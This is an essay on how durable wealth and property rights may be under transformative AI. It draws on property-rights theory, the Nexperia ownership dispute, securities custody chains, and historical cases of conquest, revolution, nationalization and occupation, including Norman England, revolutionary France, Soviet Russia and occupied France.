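# How Durable Wealth and Property Rights Are Under Transformative AI

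## What ownership consists of and how it can end

Owning an asset means being able to use it, take the income from it, sell it and keep others away from it, and having other people, including officials, mostly accept this. Wealth is the value of everything a person or institution owns, minus debts. Owners have lost wealth to armies, revolutionary governments, tax collectors and debtors who went bankrupt. Others have kept everything they had, but newer fortunes have grown larger than theirs.

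The durability of a holding is how likely it is to stay with its owner and remain useful through a given upheaval. If artificial intelligence (AI) advances enough to do most paid work, it could change who holds power, what assets earn, and how much a person without assets has to fall back on.

### Title, control and productive capacity

Economists use "property right" in two senses. *The property rights model* (Barzel, 2012) distinguishes legal rights from economic rights. A legal right is one that a state assigns to a person. An economic right is the person's expected ability to consume what an asset yields, either directly or by exchanging it. People ultimately want the economic right, and the legal right is a means to it.

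Title is a claim to an asset that a legal system records and promises to enforce. Control is the practical ability to use an asset, draw income from it and exclude others, with or without title.

In *Economic Property Rights*, a chapter from a later edition of the book, Barzel and Douglas Allen argue that legal rights usually strengthen economic rights but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. A thief can use stolen goods without holding title to them. A person with every legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 at night may still be robbed. Employees who print their Christmas letters on the office copier have a small economic right over a machine that belongs to the firm, because stopping them would cost too much. On this account, lacking a deed makes squatters less secure than legal owners only because they can expect less help from the police and the courts.

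Barzel and Allen treat the strength of a right as the probability that the owner's choice will take effect. An asset has many attributes, such as the soil, location and buildings of a piece of land, and an owner can have several rights over each, such as the rights to use it, sell it and keep others off. They therefore describe a person's ownership as a grid, with a number between 0 and 1 for each right over each attribute. A grid of all ones is a theoretical benchmark that owners almost never reach, because other people and nature interfere. They then write economic rights as a function of legal rights, moral claims, social norms and other factors. They give the function no specific form, so it can't be used to make estimates, but it shows that an owner's control can weaken while legal title stays unchanged.

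*Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) quotes an earlier definition in which Barzel bases property rights on what people "believe they can do". This helps explain behavior, because people invest or flee according to what they expect. It fits durability less well, because durability depends on what owners can actually do, and they can be badly wrong about what they will be able to do in a crisis.

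Geoffrey Hodgson, another economist, objects to the whole vocabulary. In *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights* (2015), he argues that Barzel's economic right is only possession, and that a right requires recognition by a legitimate legal authority. Using separate names for possession and legal right answers part of this objection, but two of his other points still hold. People obey property law partly because they regard the authority behind it as legitimate, not only because they have weighed the penalty. An owner can also pledge title as security for a loan, which mere possession does not allow. Both points suggest that title is itself a source of control, because a claim that neighbors and officials think rightful needs less force to defend it.

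Productive capacity is the equipment, knowledge, people and organization that produce goods and services, regardless of who holds title to them. A recent dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia separated all three. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened, citing governance and the security of Europe's chip supply. In October a chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Wingtech's controlling figure as a director of Nexperia and transferred all but one of the company's shares to an administrator. The government suspended its order that November, but the court's measures remained in place.

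In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of the company, as ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026) reported. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denied that it had expropriated the owner, that is, taken its property without full payment. It said the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", the shareholder through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, and that the owner had only lost its majority of votes for the length of the proceedings. The court left one share with the owner so that the owner could attend the general meeting and see shareholder information. The owner kept title, but on Barzel and Allen's grid its number for voting fell to about zero, while its number for information stayed high.

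Nexperia's factories split into two groups. The company made its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that packages and tests chips had accounted for about 70 percent of shipments. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the Chinese side could no longer get European wafers and the Dutch side could no longer use the Chinese plants. By September 2026 the Chinese side had found local wafer makers and was gradually recovering output. The split destroyed no factories, but it ended the organization that connected them, which was also part of Nexperia's productive capacity.

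Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares lost more than 70 percent of their value over the year to mid-November. Holders of its Shanghai-listed shares therefore lost heavily, although no court had changed their title or voting rights.

### What one share depends on

When someone buys a share in a listed US company through a broker, the company's share register, kept by a transfer agent, usually names Cede & Co. as the holder instead of the buyer. Cede & Co. is the nominee of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the main US securities depository. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, calls this holding in "street name". According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, DTC keeps accounts of which brokers hold shares through it, and each broker keeps accounts of its own customers. The buyer's ownership is thus an entry in the broker's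 books, which depends on an entry in DTC's books, which depends on an entry in the register.

The broker here is a custodian, a firm that holds assets for someone else, and it could fail. New York law deals with this in the New York State Senate's *Property Interest of Entitlement Holder in Financial Asset held by Securities Intermediary* (2014). The shares that a broker needs to cover its customers' holdings do not belong to the broker, and most of its creditors cannot reach them. Each customer has a proportional interest in all the shares of that kind that the broker holds, regardless of who bought first. If customers are entitled to 1,000 shares and the failed broker holds only 800, a customer entitled to 100 has a property interest in 80. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, to which nearly all US brokers belong, then advances up to $500,000 per customer toward the shortfall,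 including at most $250,000 for cash. It does not cover a fall in the share's price.

The customer is unlikely to recover the missing shares themselves, because the same statute protects a buyer who paid for them, obtained control and did not collude with the broker. Even in a well-run system, the law sometimes protects the new holder over the old one, because a market in which any purchase could be undone would be of little use.

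An owner can shorten the chain by registering the share directly in their own name on the company's books. This removes the broker and the depository from the record, but the register and the company remain. Some enthusiasts hope that blockchain tokens will shorten the chain further. DTCC's *Tokenization and Ownership Records* (2026) points out that when the same security exists on several blockchains, somebody must still reconcile the records and prevent double counting. DTCC has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it runs the depository, but the problem is real.

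Ownership records depend on people who can enforce them. If a broker refuses to hand over a share, the owner goes to court, and if the broker ignores the judgment, officers of the state seize what it owes. The company needs the same protection for its buildings, machines and contracts, or the share is worth nothing even if the owner's claim to it is secure. A court's power is strongest where its own officers can act. In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in a Chinese court, with penalties of up to 300 million euros for disobeying its measures. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A court in Dongguan had already frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment unit. The security of a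 share therefore depends partly on where the register is, which courts have authority over it, and which country the factories are in.

### Four things "durable" can mean

People who disagree about whether wealth will last are often answering different questions.

- Does the owner keep the asset? This is the narrowest sense, and the one that lawyers usually have in mind.
- Does the asset keep its purchasing power? A government can repay a bond in full and on time with money that buys half as much as before.
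- Does the owner keep the same share of all wealth?
- Does the holding still give influence over companies, officials or the course of events?

An owner's purchasing power can rise while their share of total wealth falls. Suppose a hypothetical fund grows 3 percent a year after inflation for 20 years while total wealth grows 10 percent a year. The fund ends with about 81 percent more purchasing power, but its share of all wealth has fallen by 73 percent. That is a good result for someone who needs the fund to pay for food and medicine, but probably a bad one for someone who wanted it to secure influence over large decisions or to bid against richer people for scarce land. Influence also depends on more than the size of an owner's share. Wingtech remained the legal owner of all of Nexperia but could not choose its managers, and in other companies a founder with a small stake and special voting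 rights can outvote everyone else.

The second question probably matters most to a retired saver. An endowment with a long horizon may care about the third, and the fourth is relevant to a legislator worried about concentrated power. If an estimate of durability doesn't specify which question it addresses, readers will find it hard to check and can easily misread it.

### What AI could change

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Labor-replacing AI is a narrower idea, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Labor-replacing AI would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could transform the economy while people still earned wages.

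The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. If people earn 60 percent of national income by working, the capital share is 40 percent. Under labor-replacing AI it could approach 100 percent, in which case nearly everyone would depend on owning assets or on receiving payments from those who do. A family that loses its savings today can usually earn money again, but this would be harder if nobody needed to hire them. Whether existing owners would be the ones to gain from a higher capital share is disputed.

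By late 2026 AI could do a good deal of paid work, especially programming, but it had not replaced labor in general. Labor's share of income is a rough measure of how far AI is from doing so. In the US, that share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the series back to 1947 and shows a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960. AI can't explain the whole decline. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, as EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reported, and the share had mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so it was already low before today's AI systems existed. The series covers only nonfarm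 business, so the remaining 47.2 percent only approximates the capital share. Still, more than half of the income it covers goes to people for their work, so the economy is far from having little use for workers.

### How ownership ends

The usual ways ownership ends differ in how they affect title, control and productive capacity. The table shows the typical pattern for each, but real cases often combine several of them.

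| Event | Title | Control | Productive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest: a foreign power takes territory | The new ruler may honor, rewrite or void it | Passes to the conqueror or its allies | Often suffers damage in the fighting |
| Revolution: a domestic movement overthrows the government | The new government may void it for whole classes of owner | Passes to the state or to occupiers | Depends on whether skilled people stay |
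| Nationalization: a state takes over a company or industry by law | Passes to the state, with or without payment | Passes to the state | Usually intact at first |
| Taxation | Stays with the owner | Stays, less what the state collects | Usually intact at first |
| Default: a debtor does not pay | The claim survives on paper | The creditor gets little or nothing | Often intact, in other hands |
| Collapse of records | The owner cannot prove it | Stays with whoever has possession | Intact |
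| Dilution: the owner's share shrinks | Intact | Intact, over a smaller part of the whole | Often growing |

Nationalization counts as expropriation only when the state pays less than the full value. Taxation is harder to classify because it can take much of a holding without any single year looking like a seizure. Over 50 years, a levy of 1 percent a year removes about 40 percent of a holding that does not grow. Dilution is the easiest to overlook because nobody takes anything. An owner of 100 of a company's 1,000 shares has a tenth of the company. If the company issues another 1,000 shares to other people, that owner still has 100 shares but only a twentieth of the company. Similarly, old wealth becomes a smaller share of a whole economy's wealth when new wealth appears faster than old wealth grows.

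A judgment about how secure a particular holding is will be easiest to check if it takes the questions in a fixed order. The first is what threatens the holding, since an invasion and a tax endanger different things, and past seizures give some idea of how much owners lose. The second is what kind of asset it is, and in particular whether a new ruler could take it and still use it. The third is which institutions protect the claim and whether the people in power gain by respecting it, which automation may change. An owner whose claim would survive all this can still have their share diluted. AI adds two questions that earlier owners never faced: whether AI systems would respect human property, and how secure shares in the companies that build them are.

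Land, data centers, money and other assets can be compared by their hazard rate, the chance that an owner who has kept a holding until now loses it in the coming year. If the hazard rate stays at 1 percent, the owner has about a 78 percent chance of keeping the holding for 25 years. An upheaval makes it doubtful that the rate would stay constant.

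## What conquest, revolution and nationalization took from owners

Foreign armies, revolutionaries and established governments have all taken property on a large scale, but owners' losses have varied widely. Twenty years after the Norman Conquest, English laypeople held only about 5 percent of the income from England's land. The nobles of one French department ended the French Revolution with about 94 percent of the land they had owned as a group. Compensation also varied, and it went most reliably to owners with influence over the government that paid it.

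Historians have studied these cases closely because so much property changed hands. The cases therefore show how bad losses can get, but they are a poor guide to how often such losses happen.

### England after 1066

Duke William of Normandy invaded England in 1066 and took the throne. In 1086 his officials compiled Domesday Book, a survey of who held land in most of England then and before the conquest. Few confiscations before modern times left such a record. Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, are matching the survey's roughly 29,000 pieces of property to individual people. They provisionally estimate that people who had lived in England before the conquest held about 8 percent of landed wealth in 1086, measured as the yearly income that lords drew from land. The historian Hugh Thomas had earlier estimated 4 percent.

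Even the higher figure overstates how well English families fared. It includes some Normans who had settled before 1066, and more than a third of that land belonged to fifteen bishops, abbots and other religious figures, most of whom held it for their church. Without them, the share is about 5 percent.

William roughly doubled the income of the royal estates, and about 150 people, including him, ended up with nine-tenths of landed wealth. Only 26 of the new lay lords got half or more of their land from a single earlier holder. The rest built their estates from pieces of many earlier holdings, so an English family would often have had to recover its land from several lords.

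Small owners also lost heavily. The number of recorded landholders with an income of £1 a year or less fell from about 34,000 in 1066 to about 3,200 in 1086, and the value of their land fell by 83 percent. Domesday's compilers had reclassified most of those who dropped out of the count as peasants on a lord's manor, presumably because their position had worsened. Many probably kept farming the same fields while a lord took more of what they grew. The comparison is rough because Domesday records lordship much more fully for 1086 than for 1066.

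William first took the estates of men who had fought for his rival Harold, and revolts over the next five years gave him reasons to take more. He gave the owners no compensation. Some English holders had to pay him for the right to keep using their land, according to GCSE History's *Changes to Landholding Under the Normans*, a revision guide for schools.

The land kept producing after the conquest. Total landed wealth was 5 percent higher in 1086 than in 1066, although William's army had devastated the north and the value of Yorkshire had fallen by two-thirds. Part of the increase came from inflation and from lords forcing peasants to pay higher rents. The new lords needed the peasants but not the old lords, which helps explain why they replaced the old lords so completely.

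Baxter and Lewis call the Norman Conquest of 1066 the most comprehensive takeover of an elite in England's recorded history. Other conquerors have taken less. Guive points out in *The case for AI property rights* that some royal houses in India kept their lands under British rule until 1948.

### France after 1789

In November 1789 revolutionary France's National Assembly voted to nationalize Catholic Church property to deal with the state's debts, and officials then sold it at auction. In 1792 the government also seized the property of émigrés, many of them nobles, who had fled abroad. Historians long thought that these measures transferred as much as 17 percent of France's land. Béaur (2008), in *Révolution et redistribution des richesses dans les campagnes*, puts the total at just under 10 percent of the country's land, with just under 6 percent coming from the Church.

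Local figures varied widely around those national averages. The Church had owned about 40 percent of the land near Cambrai, in the north, while in many villages the sales covered 1 percent. Peasants bought perhaps a third of what the state sold, and richer townspeople and farmers bought most of the rest. The Church lost almost all its property. In return, the state paid the clergy's salaries for a time. The monarchy that returned after Napoleon's defeat let the buyers keep what they had bought.

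Nobles did better. Bodinier (1991), in *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure*, traced their land through every stage of the sales in the Eure, a department in Normandy. They had owned at least 125,000 hectares. The state seized about 80,000 hectares in the department but sold only about 23,400, almost all of it from nobles. Families bought some of this back, which cut the loss to just under 16,000 hectares. Nobles had also bought about 7,100 hectares of former Church and Crown land. After a few smaller purchases, the net loss was 7,500 hectares, or 6 percent. (This counts Napoleon as a noble, because he bought an estate near Évreux for Joséphine.)

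Families had several ways to keep or recover their property. When an émigré's parents were still alive, the state claimed only the share the émigré would have inherited. Relatives could then buy the whole estate and pay the state for that share alone. The sisters of one émigré bought back a château and 319 hectares for about 263,000 livres, of which the state received about 59,000. Other families bought through front men, or waited years until the new owner was willing to resell. Later governments returned most of what the state had not yet sold.

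The 6 percent figure is a poor estimate of what any one noble family could expect. Most of the nobles whose land the state sold recovered none of it, while a few others made large gains. The figure also leaves out feudal dues, the payments that peasants owed to their lords. The Assembly abolished some of these dues in August 1789 and told peasants to buy out the rest. Few did, and in July 1793 the government canceled the remaining dues without compensating the lords. Bodinier considers the lost income far from negligible.

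In 1825, about thirty years after most of the sales, the restored monarchy wanted to reward its supporters and gave former owners government bonds paying 3 percent a year. This came too late for owners who had already died. Officials deducted any debts the revolutionary state had paid on an émigré's behalf and allowed nothing for furniture, gold, silver or lost rents.

Some people lost wealth without having anything confiscated. The government had issued paper money, the assignat, backed by the property it was selling. As the assignat collapsed, buyers paying for land in installments ended up paying very little, and other debtors gained in the same way at their lenders' expense. The early buyers hadn't known this would happen. Béaur describes a tenant farmer north of Paris who bought the farm he rented at full price, with years of debt ahead of him, partly because he feared a new owner would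 evict him.

*The Effects of Land Redistribution* reports that French districts where more Church land changed hands during the Revolution had higher farm productivity in 1841 and 1852, and more investment in irrigation. The study links the gains to auctions that left land ownership more unequal. Because it compares districts with each other, it can't show whether the Revolution as a whole helped or hurt farming. It does suggest that expropriation followed by sale to private owners can preserve productive capacity, even though the original owners lose their property.

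### Russia after 1917

The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and abolished landlords' ownership of land the next day, without compensation. They nationalized the banks in December, repudiated the state's debts in February 1918 and took over large-scale industry in June. In under eight months they had wiped out most of the large private fortunes in the territory they controlled. Owners with money or relatives abroad kept something. French holders of Russian bonds waited until the 1990s for a settlement worth a small fraction of what they had lent.

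The Bolshevik government's policy from 1918 to 1921 was known as War Communism. According to Guive, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade. Their 1919 program also promised steps toward abolishing money.

Russia's economy collapsed between 1917 and 1921. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011) reconstructs the country's national income from records of crops, industrial goods and the output of other sectors. Within the same borders, national income in 1917 was nearly a fifth lower than in 1913, a fall no worse than in other continental countries during the First World War. Output per head then halved between 1917 and 1919, and by 1921 national income was more than three-fifths below its 1913 level.

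Russia's civil war broke out in the same years, so the cause of the fall in output is hard to isolate. Markevich and Harrison blame confiscation and rule by decree more than the fighting. Output fell fastest before 1919, the year of the fiercest fighting between the Red and White armies, and it fell most in the sectors that the state had nationalized. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. This evidence is suggestive, but they acknowledge that 1918 is also the worst-documented year. The breakdown of the state probably caused much of the decline too. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, average incomes fell by around two-fifths by 1998, according to official figures, without a war of comparable size or a campaign against private owners.

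Officials took everything peasants grew beyond what their households needed, so peasants had no reason to grow more, and planting fell. Bad weather and wartime disruption made matters worse, and three disastrous harvests were followed by a catastrophic famine in 1921. Between 1914 and 1923, about 13 million more people died than would have died in peacetime, only one in eight of them on First World War battlefields.

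In March 1921 Lenin's government again allowed private trade and small private businesses. Recovery began the next year, although income per head did not clearly pass its 1913 level until 1934. The new policy did little for former owners, because the state kept the large factories and banks and did not return the landlords' estates. An expropriation can be permanent even if it is a disaster for the rulers who carry it out. The peasants had more leverage than the landlords because they could respond by growing less, but such leverage lasts only while a ruler needs their labor.

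### China after 1949

The Chinese Communists won the civil war in 1949 and passed a land reform law the following year. By early 1953 they had transferred a little over 40 percent of the country's farmland to around 300 million peasants, without compensating the landlords. Estimates of how many landlords were killed by officials and crowds range from several hundred thousand to a few million. Some landlord families later partly recovered their position through education, which the reformers could not redistribute like land.

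New owners who depend on a revolutionary government for their title can lose it to the same government. The government pressed the peasants who had received land into cooperatives, which controlled almost all farmland by the end of 1956. A peasant who had received a plot in 1952 might have owned it for four years.

Owners of urban businesses lost control more gradually. In 1956 the state turned most of the remaining private firms into joint enterprises that it ran. It paid the former owners 5 percent a year on the assessed value of their shares until 1966, when the Cultural Revolution began. Ten years of payments totaled about half the assessed value, and the owners had little say in the assessment.

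Foreign owners had a government to bargain for them. The United States froze Chinese assets in 1950 and settled its citizens' claims with China in 1979, roughly thirty years after the losses. China agreed to pay $80.5 million against about $197 million in recognized claims, or 41 cents on the dollar before interest.

### Foreign companies in the 1960s and 1970s

Most nationalizations of foreign companies took place in peacetime, often after a change of government. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin built the standard count of them. He counted "acts", where one act is a government forcing any number of firms in one industry to give up ownership in one year, so Sri Lanka's taking of 233 tea estates could count the same as Peru's taking of a single huge oil company. Kobrin chose this unit because firms differ too much in size to compare, so his counts measure how often governments acted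 and not how much owners lost.

*Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) reports 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985, based on Kobrin's data. The number began to rise by the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries over the period, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, about 13 each, while the others averaged fewer than one.

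Those 28 governments took foreign firms in every major sector, including banking, mining and manufacturing. Nineteen had come to power by force or at the end of a violent struggle for independence. Seven had won power peacefully. In the other two, Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago, established leaders took firms in response to pressure from radicals. Some observers argue that in Morocco the former owners kept effective control, so little changed except legal title.

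Kennedy argues that these governments were reacting against dependence on foreigners, usually a legacy of colonial rule. He compares Chile under Salvador Allende with Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil under leaders who also favored state ownership. Only Allende nationalized on a massive scale. Foreign companies still owned Chile's copper mines, the country's most important industry, whereas the other three countries had already nationalized their key resources or had never let foreigners dominate them. Four countries are too few to prove his argument, and many governments with colonial pasts and military backing took little. Even so, the hazard rate for a foreign-owned mine probably jumps when a nationalist movement takes power, so an average over quiet years would understate the risk at such times.

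Why did the wave end? Kobrin offered four reasons:

- Governments had already taken almost all of the most sensitive targets, such as oil and mining, by 1976.
- Colonial rule had become a more distant memory, and attitudes to foreign firms had grown more pragmatic.
- Governments had become better at regulating and taxing foreign firms, so they could get much of what they wanted without owning them.
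- After the oil shocks, indebted countries needed foreign capital and could less afford to frighten it away.

If governments stopped seizing foreign firms because they had run out of targets, the decline is not evidence that they had come to respect foreign property. If they stopped because regulation worked better, the change might last, although owners could still lose income through taxes and rules. Kobrin gave the most weight to this reason. Kennedy doubted that the decline would last and warned in 1992 that seizures could return if foreign firms regained control of key industries while countries struggled with debt. A smaller wave of seizures came in the 2000s, when Venezuela and Bolivia took greater control of their oil and gas. In 2012 Argentina seized 51 percent of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner, Repsol.

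Compensation is hard to summarize with one number. *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, by the US government's audit office (GAO), found it "virtually impossible" to get complete figures even for the value of what governments had taken from American investors. Governments commonly paid something, but often late and less than the owner thought the business was worth. They often offered book value, roughly what the company had spent on its assets minus wear, while owners tended to want payment for future profits. The United States demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, while a 1962 United Nations resolution called only for "appropriate" compensation.

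Compensation also depended on who held power afterward. Allende's government calculated that the largest copper companies had made excess profits, deducted these from their compensation and concluded that it owed them nothing. After the 1973 coup the military government agreed to pay. Argentina settled with Repsol in 2014 for about $5 billion in bonds, roughly half of what the company had claimed.

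### Ending slavery and paying the slaveholders

A state can also abolish a kind of property. Britain's Parliament did this in 1833, when it passed an act to end slavery in most British colonies. It set aside £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, for the owners of roughly 800,000 enslaved people in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape. This was somewhat less than half the market value that officials assigned to those people.

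The enslaved received nothing. All but young children had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices", mostly without pay, until 1838. Their labor in effect compensated the slaveholders a second time, on top of the cash. The government borrowed most of that cash and did not repay the last of the related debt until 2015.

Britain paid its slaveholders because they and their allies sat in Parliament, and abolition needed votes. American slaveholders fought a war over slavery and lost, and the Fourteenth Amendment then barred compensating them for the people freed. French nobles likewise had no power over the government that canceled their feudal dues without payment in 1793. Legal principle also mattered in Britain, where many members of Parliament accepted that the state should pay for property it had recognized. But that principle protected only people the law already counted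 as owners, and Parliament did not think it owed the enslaved anything for their labor.

### Violence and inequality

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in economic inequality have nearly always come from four violent causes: wars that mobilized whole societies, revolutions that remade them, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. The Russian and Chinese revolutions are among his clearest examples. Epidemics reduced inequality without anyone seizing property. After the Black Death, workers were scarce, so wages rose and landowners' incomes fell.

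Scheidel's claim is about inequality, which can stay the same while every owner changes. In 1066 the 63 richest landholders in England held half of its landed wealth. In 1086 the 57 richest held 52 percent, after allowing for land they had granted to tenants. The conquest ruined nearly every large English landowner, yet a measure of inequality would show almost no change. Scheidel's claim therefore can't be used on its own to judge how safe a holding is.

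The main criticism of Scheidel is that he gives too little credit to peaceful change. The economist Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth in Western countries became more evenly spread over the 20th century mostly because ordinary households acquired homes and pension savings, and less because of wars and high taxes on the rich. Sweden fits Scheidel's argument poorly because it stayed out of both world wars and still became much more equal. Scheidel replies that Sweden also mobilized, and that the threat of war contributed to its reforms.

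Scheidel's account seems strongest for sudden falls, such as those in Russia and China, and weaker for the slow decline in the West. If Waldenström is right, many rich families in the 20th century kept most of what they owned but lost part of their share of total wealth because other people's wealth grew faster.

### The cases compared

| Threat | Assets hit | Speed | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
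| Conquest: England, 1066 | Land of almost all English lords, and of many free peasants | Largely within 5 years, nearly complete within 20 | None, and some holders paid to stay |
| Revolution: French Church, 1789 | Land and buildings | Most sales within about 6 years | Salaries for the clergy |
| Revolution: French émigrés, 1792 | Land, houses and valuables | Seizure in months, most sales by 1804 | Bonds in 1825, for part of the loss |
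| Revolution: French feudal dues, 1789 | Lords' income from peasants | 4 years | Almost none |
| Revolution: Russia, 1917 | Land, banks, large industry, state bonds | Under 8 months | None at the time, a fraction for some foreign bondholders decades later |
| Revolution: Chinese landlords, 1950 | Farmland | About 3 years | None |
| Revolution: Chinese business owners, 1956 | Private firms | About 1 year for most remaining firms | 5 percent of assessed value a year for 10 years |
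| Nationalization: foreign firms, mainly 1960s and 1970s | Mines, oil, banks, plantations | Often a single decree | Common, but often partial and late |
| Abolition: British slavery, 1833 | Legal ownership of people | 5 years, including forced apprenticeship | £20 million to slaveholders, nothing to the enslaved |

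## Which kinds of wealth a new ruler can take and use

How much a ruler gains from seizing an asset depends on the kind of asset. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer and sent some of it to Chechnya, over 1,000 kilometers away. CNN reported that the dealer had locked the machines remotely and that the combine harvesters would not start. They were still worth something as spare parts.

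An asset that a ruler can't use is somewhat safer than one they can. But rulers also seize assets out of ideology, revenge or a mistaken belief that they can run them, so an asset's usefulness alone doesn't determine whether it will be taken. The Bolsheviks kept the factories they had seized even after output collapsed.

### Four tests

A ruler has to find an asset before taking it. Nobody can hide a field or a factory, and good records make other assets almost as visible. But hiding can still work on a large scale. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* cites an estimate that clandestine production made up about 20 to 25 percent of farm output in the German-occupied Netherlands.

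When wealth is easy to move, the side that acts first has the advantage. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) quotes an account of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, in which Iraqi forces searched the computers in Kuwait City and found that the cash in the bank accounts had already been transferred out electronically. The central bank's gold was still there, and the Iraqis took it to Baghdad. Iraq returned it after losing the war.

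A seized asset's usefulness to a new ruler depends partly on whether it works without its previous owner and staff. Almost any farmers can work farmland, but a precision factory needs people who know its machines, suppliers and customers. A law firm loses most of its value if its lawyers leave.

Some wealth, such as a drug formula, can be copied while the owner keeps the original. If a rival state steals the formula, the company can still make the drug, but so can everyone else who has the formula, so the price falls and the company loses income and influence.

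| Asset | Can a ruler find it? | Can anyone move it? | Does it work without its owner and staff? | Can anyone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Easily | No | Yes, with other farmers | No |
| Gold bars | Only if the owner has not hidden them | Yes, either side can | Yes | No |
| Copper mine | Easily | No | Yes, once others have learned to run it | No |
| Precision factory | Easily | Partly, at high cost | Often badly | The designs, but not much of the know-how |
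| Surgeon's skill | Usually, from licensing records | Yes, if the surgeon can leave | No | Only through years of training |
| Trained AI model | Not always, since it is a file | Yes, within hours | Yes, on suitable computers | Yes, almost for free |

### What Germany drew from occupied France

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) examines whether a conqueror can profit from occupying a modern country. Many scholars of war used to think this was impossible, because they expected the population to strike, sabotage machines and work slowly until the occupier spent more on policing than it collected. The book tests this view against five cases: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg during the First World War, France in the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, Japan's empire, Nazi rule over Western Europe, and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe.

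Liberman concluded that a ruthless occupier can profit. A rich country has more to take, and people who live on wages can't hold out for long against someone who controls their jobs and food. Conquest failed to pay in Belgium and in the early months in the Ruhr, and he blamed this on occupiers who were not ruthless enough. His accounts leave out the cost of winning the war and of any sanctions or retaliation, so they show only whether an occupier gains from a country it already holds. He accepted that conquest usually loses money when those costs are included.

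France is the clearest case of success. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the payments to Germany for each year:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

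Adjusted for inflation, the total came to 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. By Liberman's count, France supplied about half of what Germany took from occupied Western Europe, and Germany took an even larger share of income from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway. He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered industrial country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally. More recently, Scherner and White report that money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, while Denmark delivered about a tenth, a difference they attribute to politics.

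Germany got most of this without seizing factories. It demanded 400 million francs a day, nominally to support its troops, and set an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by 50 percent or more. The French central bank credited the francs to a German account, and German agencies used them to buy French goods. The collaborationist Vichy government decided how to raise the money. Fewer than 40,000 German officers, many overage or unfit, administered all of France until 1943, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008).

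A French manufacturer who sold trucks to the German army kept the factory and received francs. The cost fell on French taxpayers, consumers and savers. Vichy covered about 30 percent of it with taxes, 36 percent by borrowing and 34 percent by creating money, and inflation after the Liberation then destroyed much of the value of the government's debt. A family that had put its savings into French government bonds could therefore lose heavily even though the Germans never seized the bonds. Factory owners could lose too. In 1945 the new French government nationalized Renault as punishment for working for the Germans and paid nothing for the founder's shares.

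### Taking the plant or taking what it makes

Germany had also looted France, mostly in 1940. The historian Alan Milward valued the loot at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, a third of it military equipment. The occupation payments came to roughly three times as much, although the two totals use slightly different price bases. An occupier who stays for several years can usually get more by drawing payments from a working economy than by looting it.

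The Soviet Union tried both methods in eastern Germany. Time's *International* explained that the Allies decided to take equipment after the Second World War because the victors of the First had demanded more money than Germany would pay. Soviet crews removed East Germany's largest factories, along with scientists and skilled workers. Time's *Business Abroad East German Recovery* put the value of the goods at $12 billion. In 1946 the Soviet Union began to change its policy by putting about 200 large plants under Soviet-owned companies, leaving them where they were and taking much of what they produced. Time dated the change to 1950, when Moscow let the East Germans rebuild and then took the profits.

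Dismantling a factory wastes value because its machines need a building, power, spare parts, suppliers of the right materials and people who know how to fix them. Some of the equipment the Soviet Union took from East Germany rusted beside railway tracks before anyone could install it. The economic historian Rainer Karlsch estimated that the Soviet Union got considerably more from East Germany's current output than from dismantled equipment.

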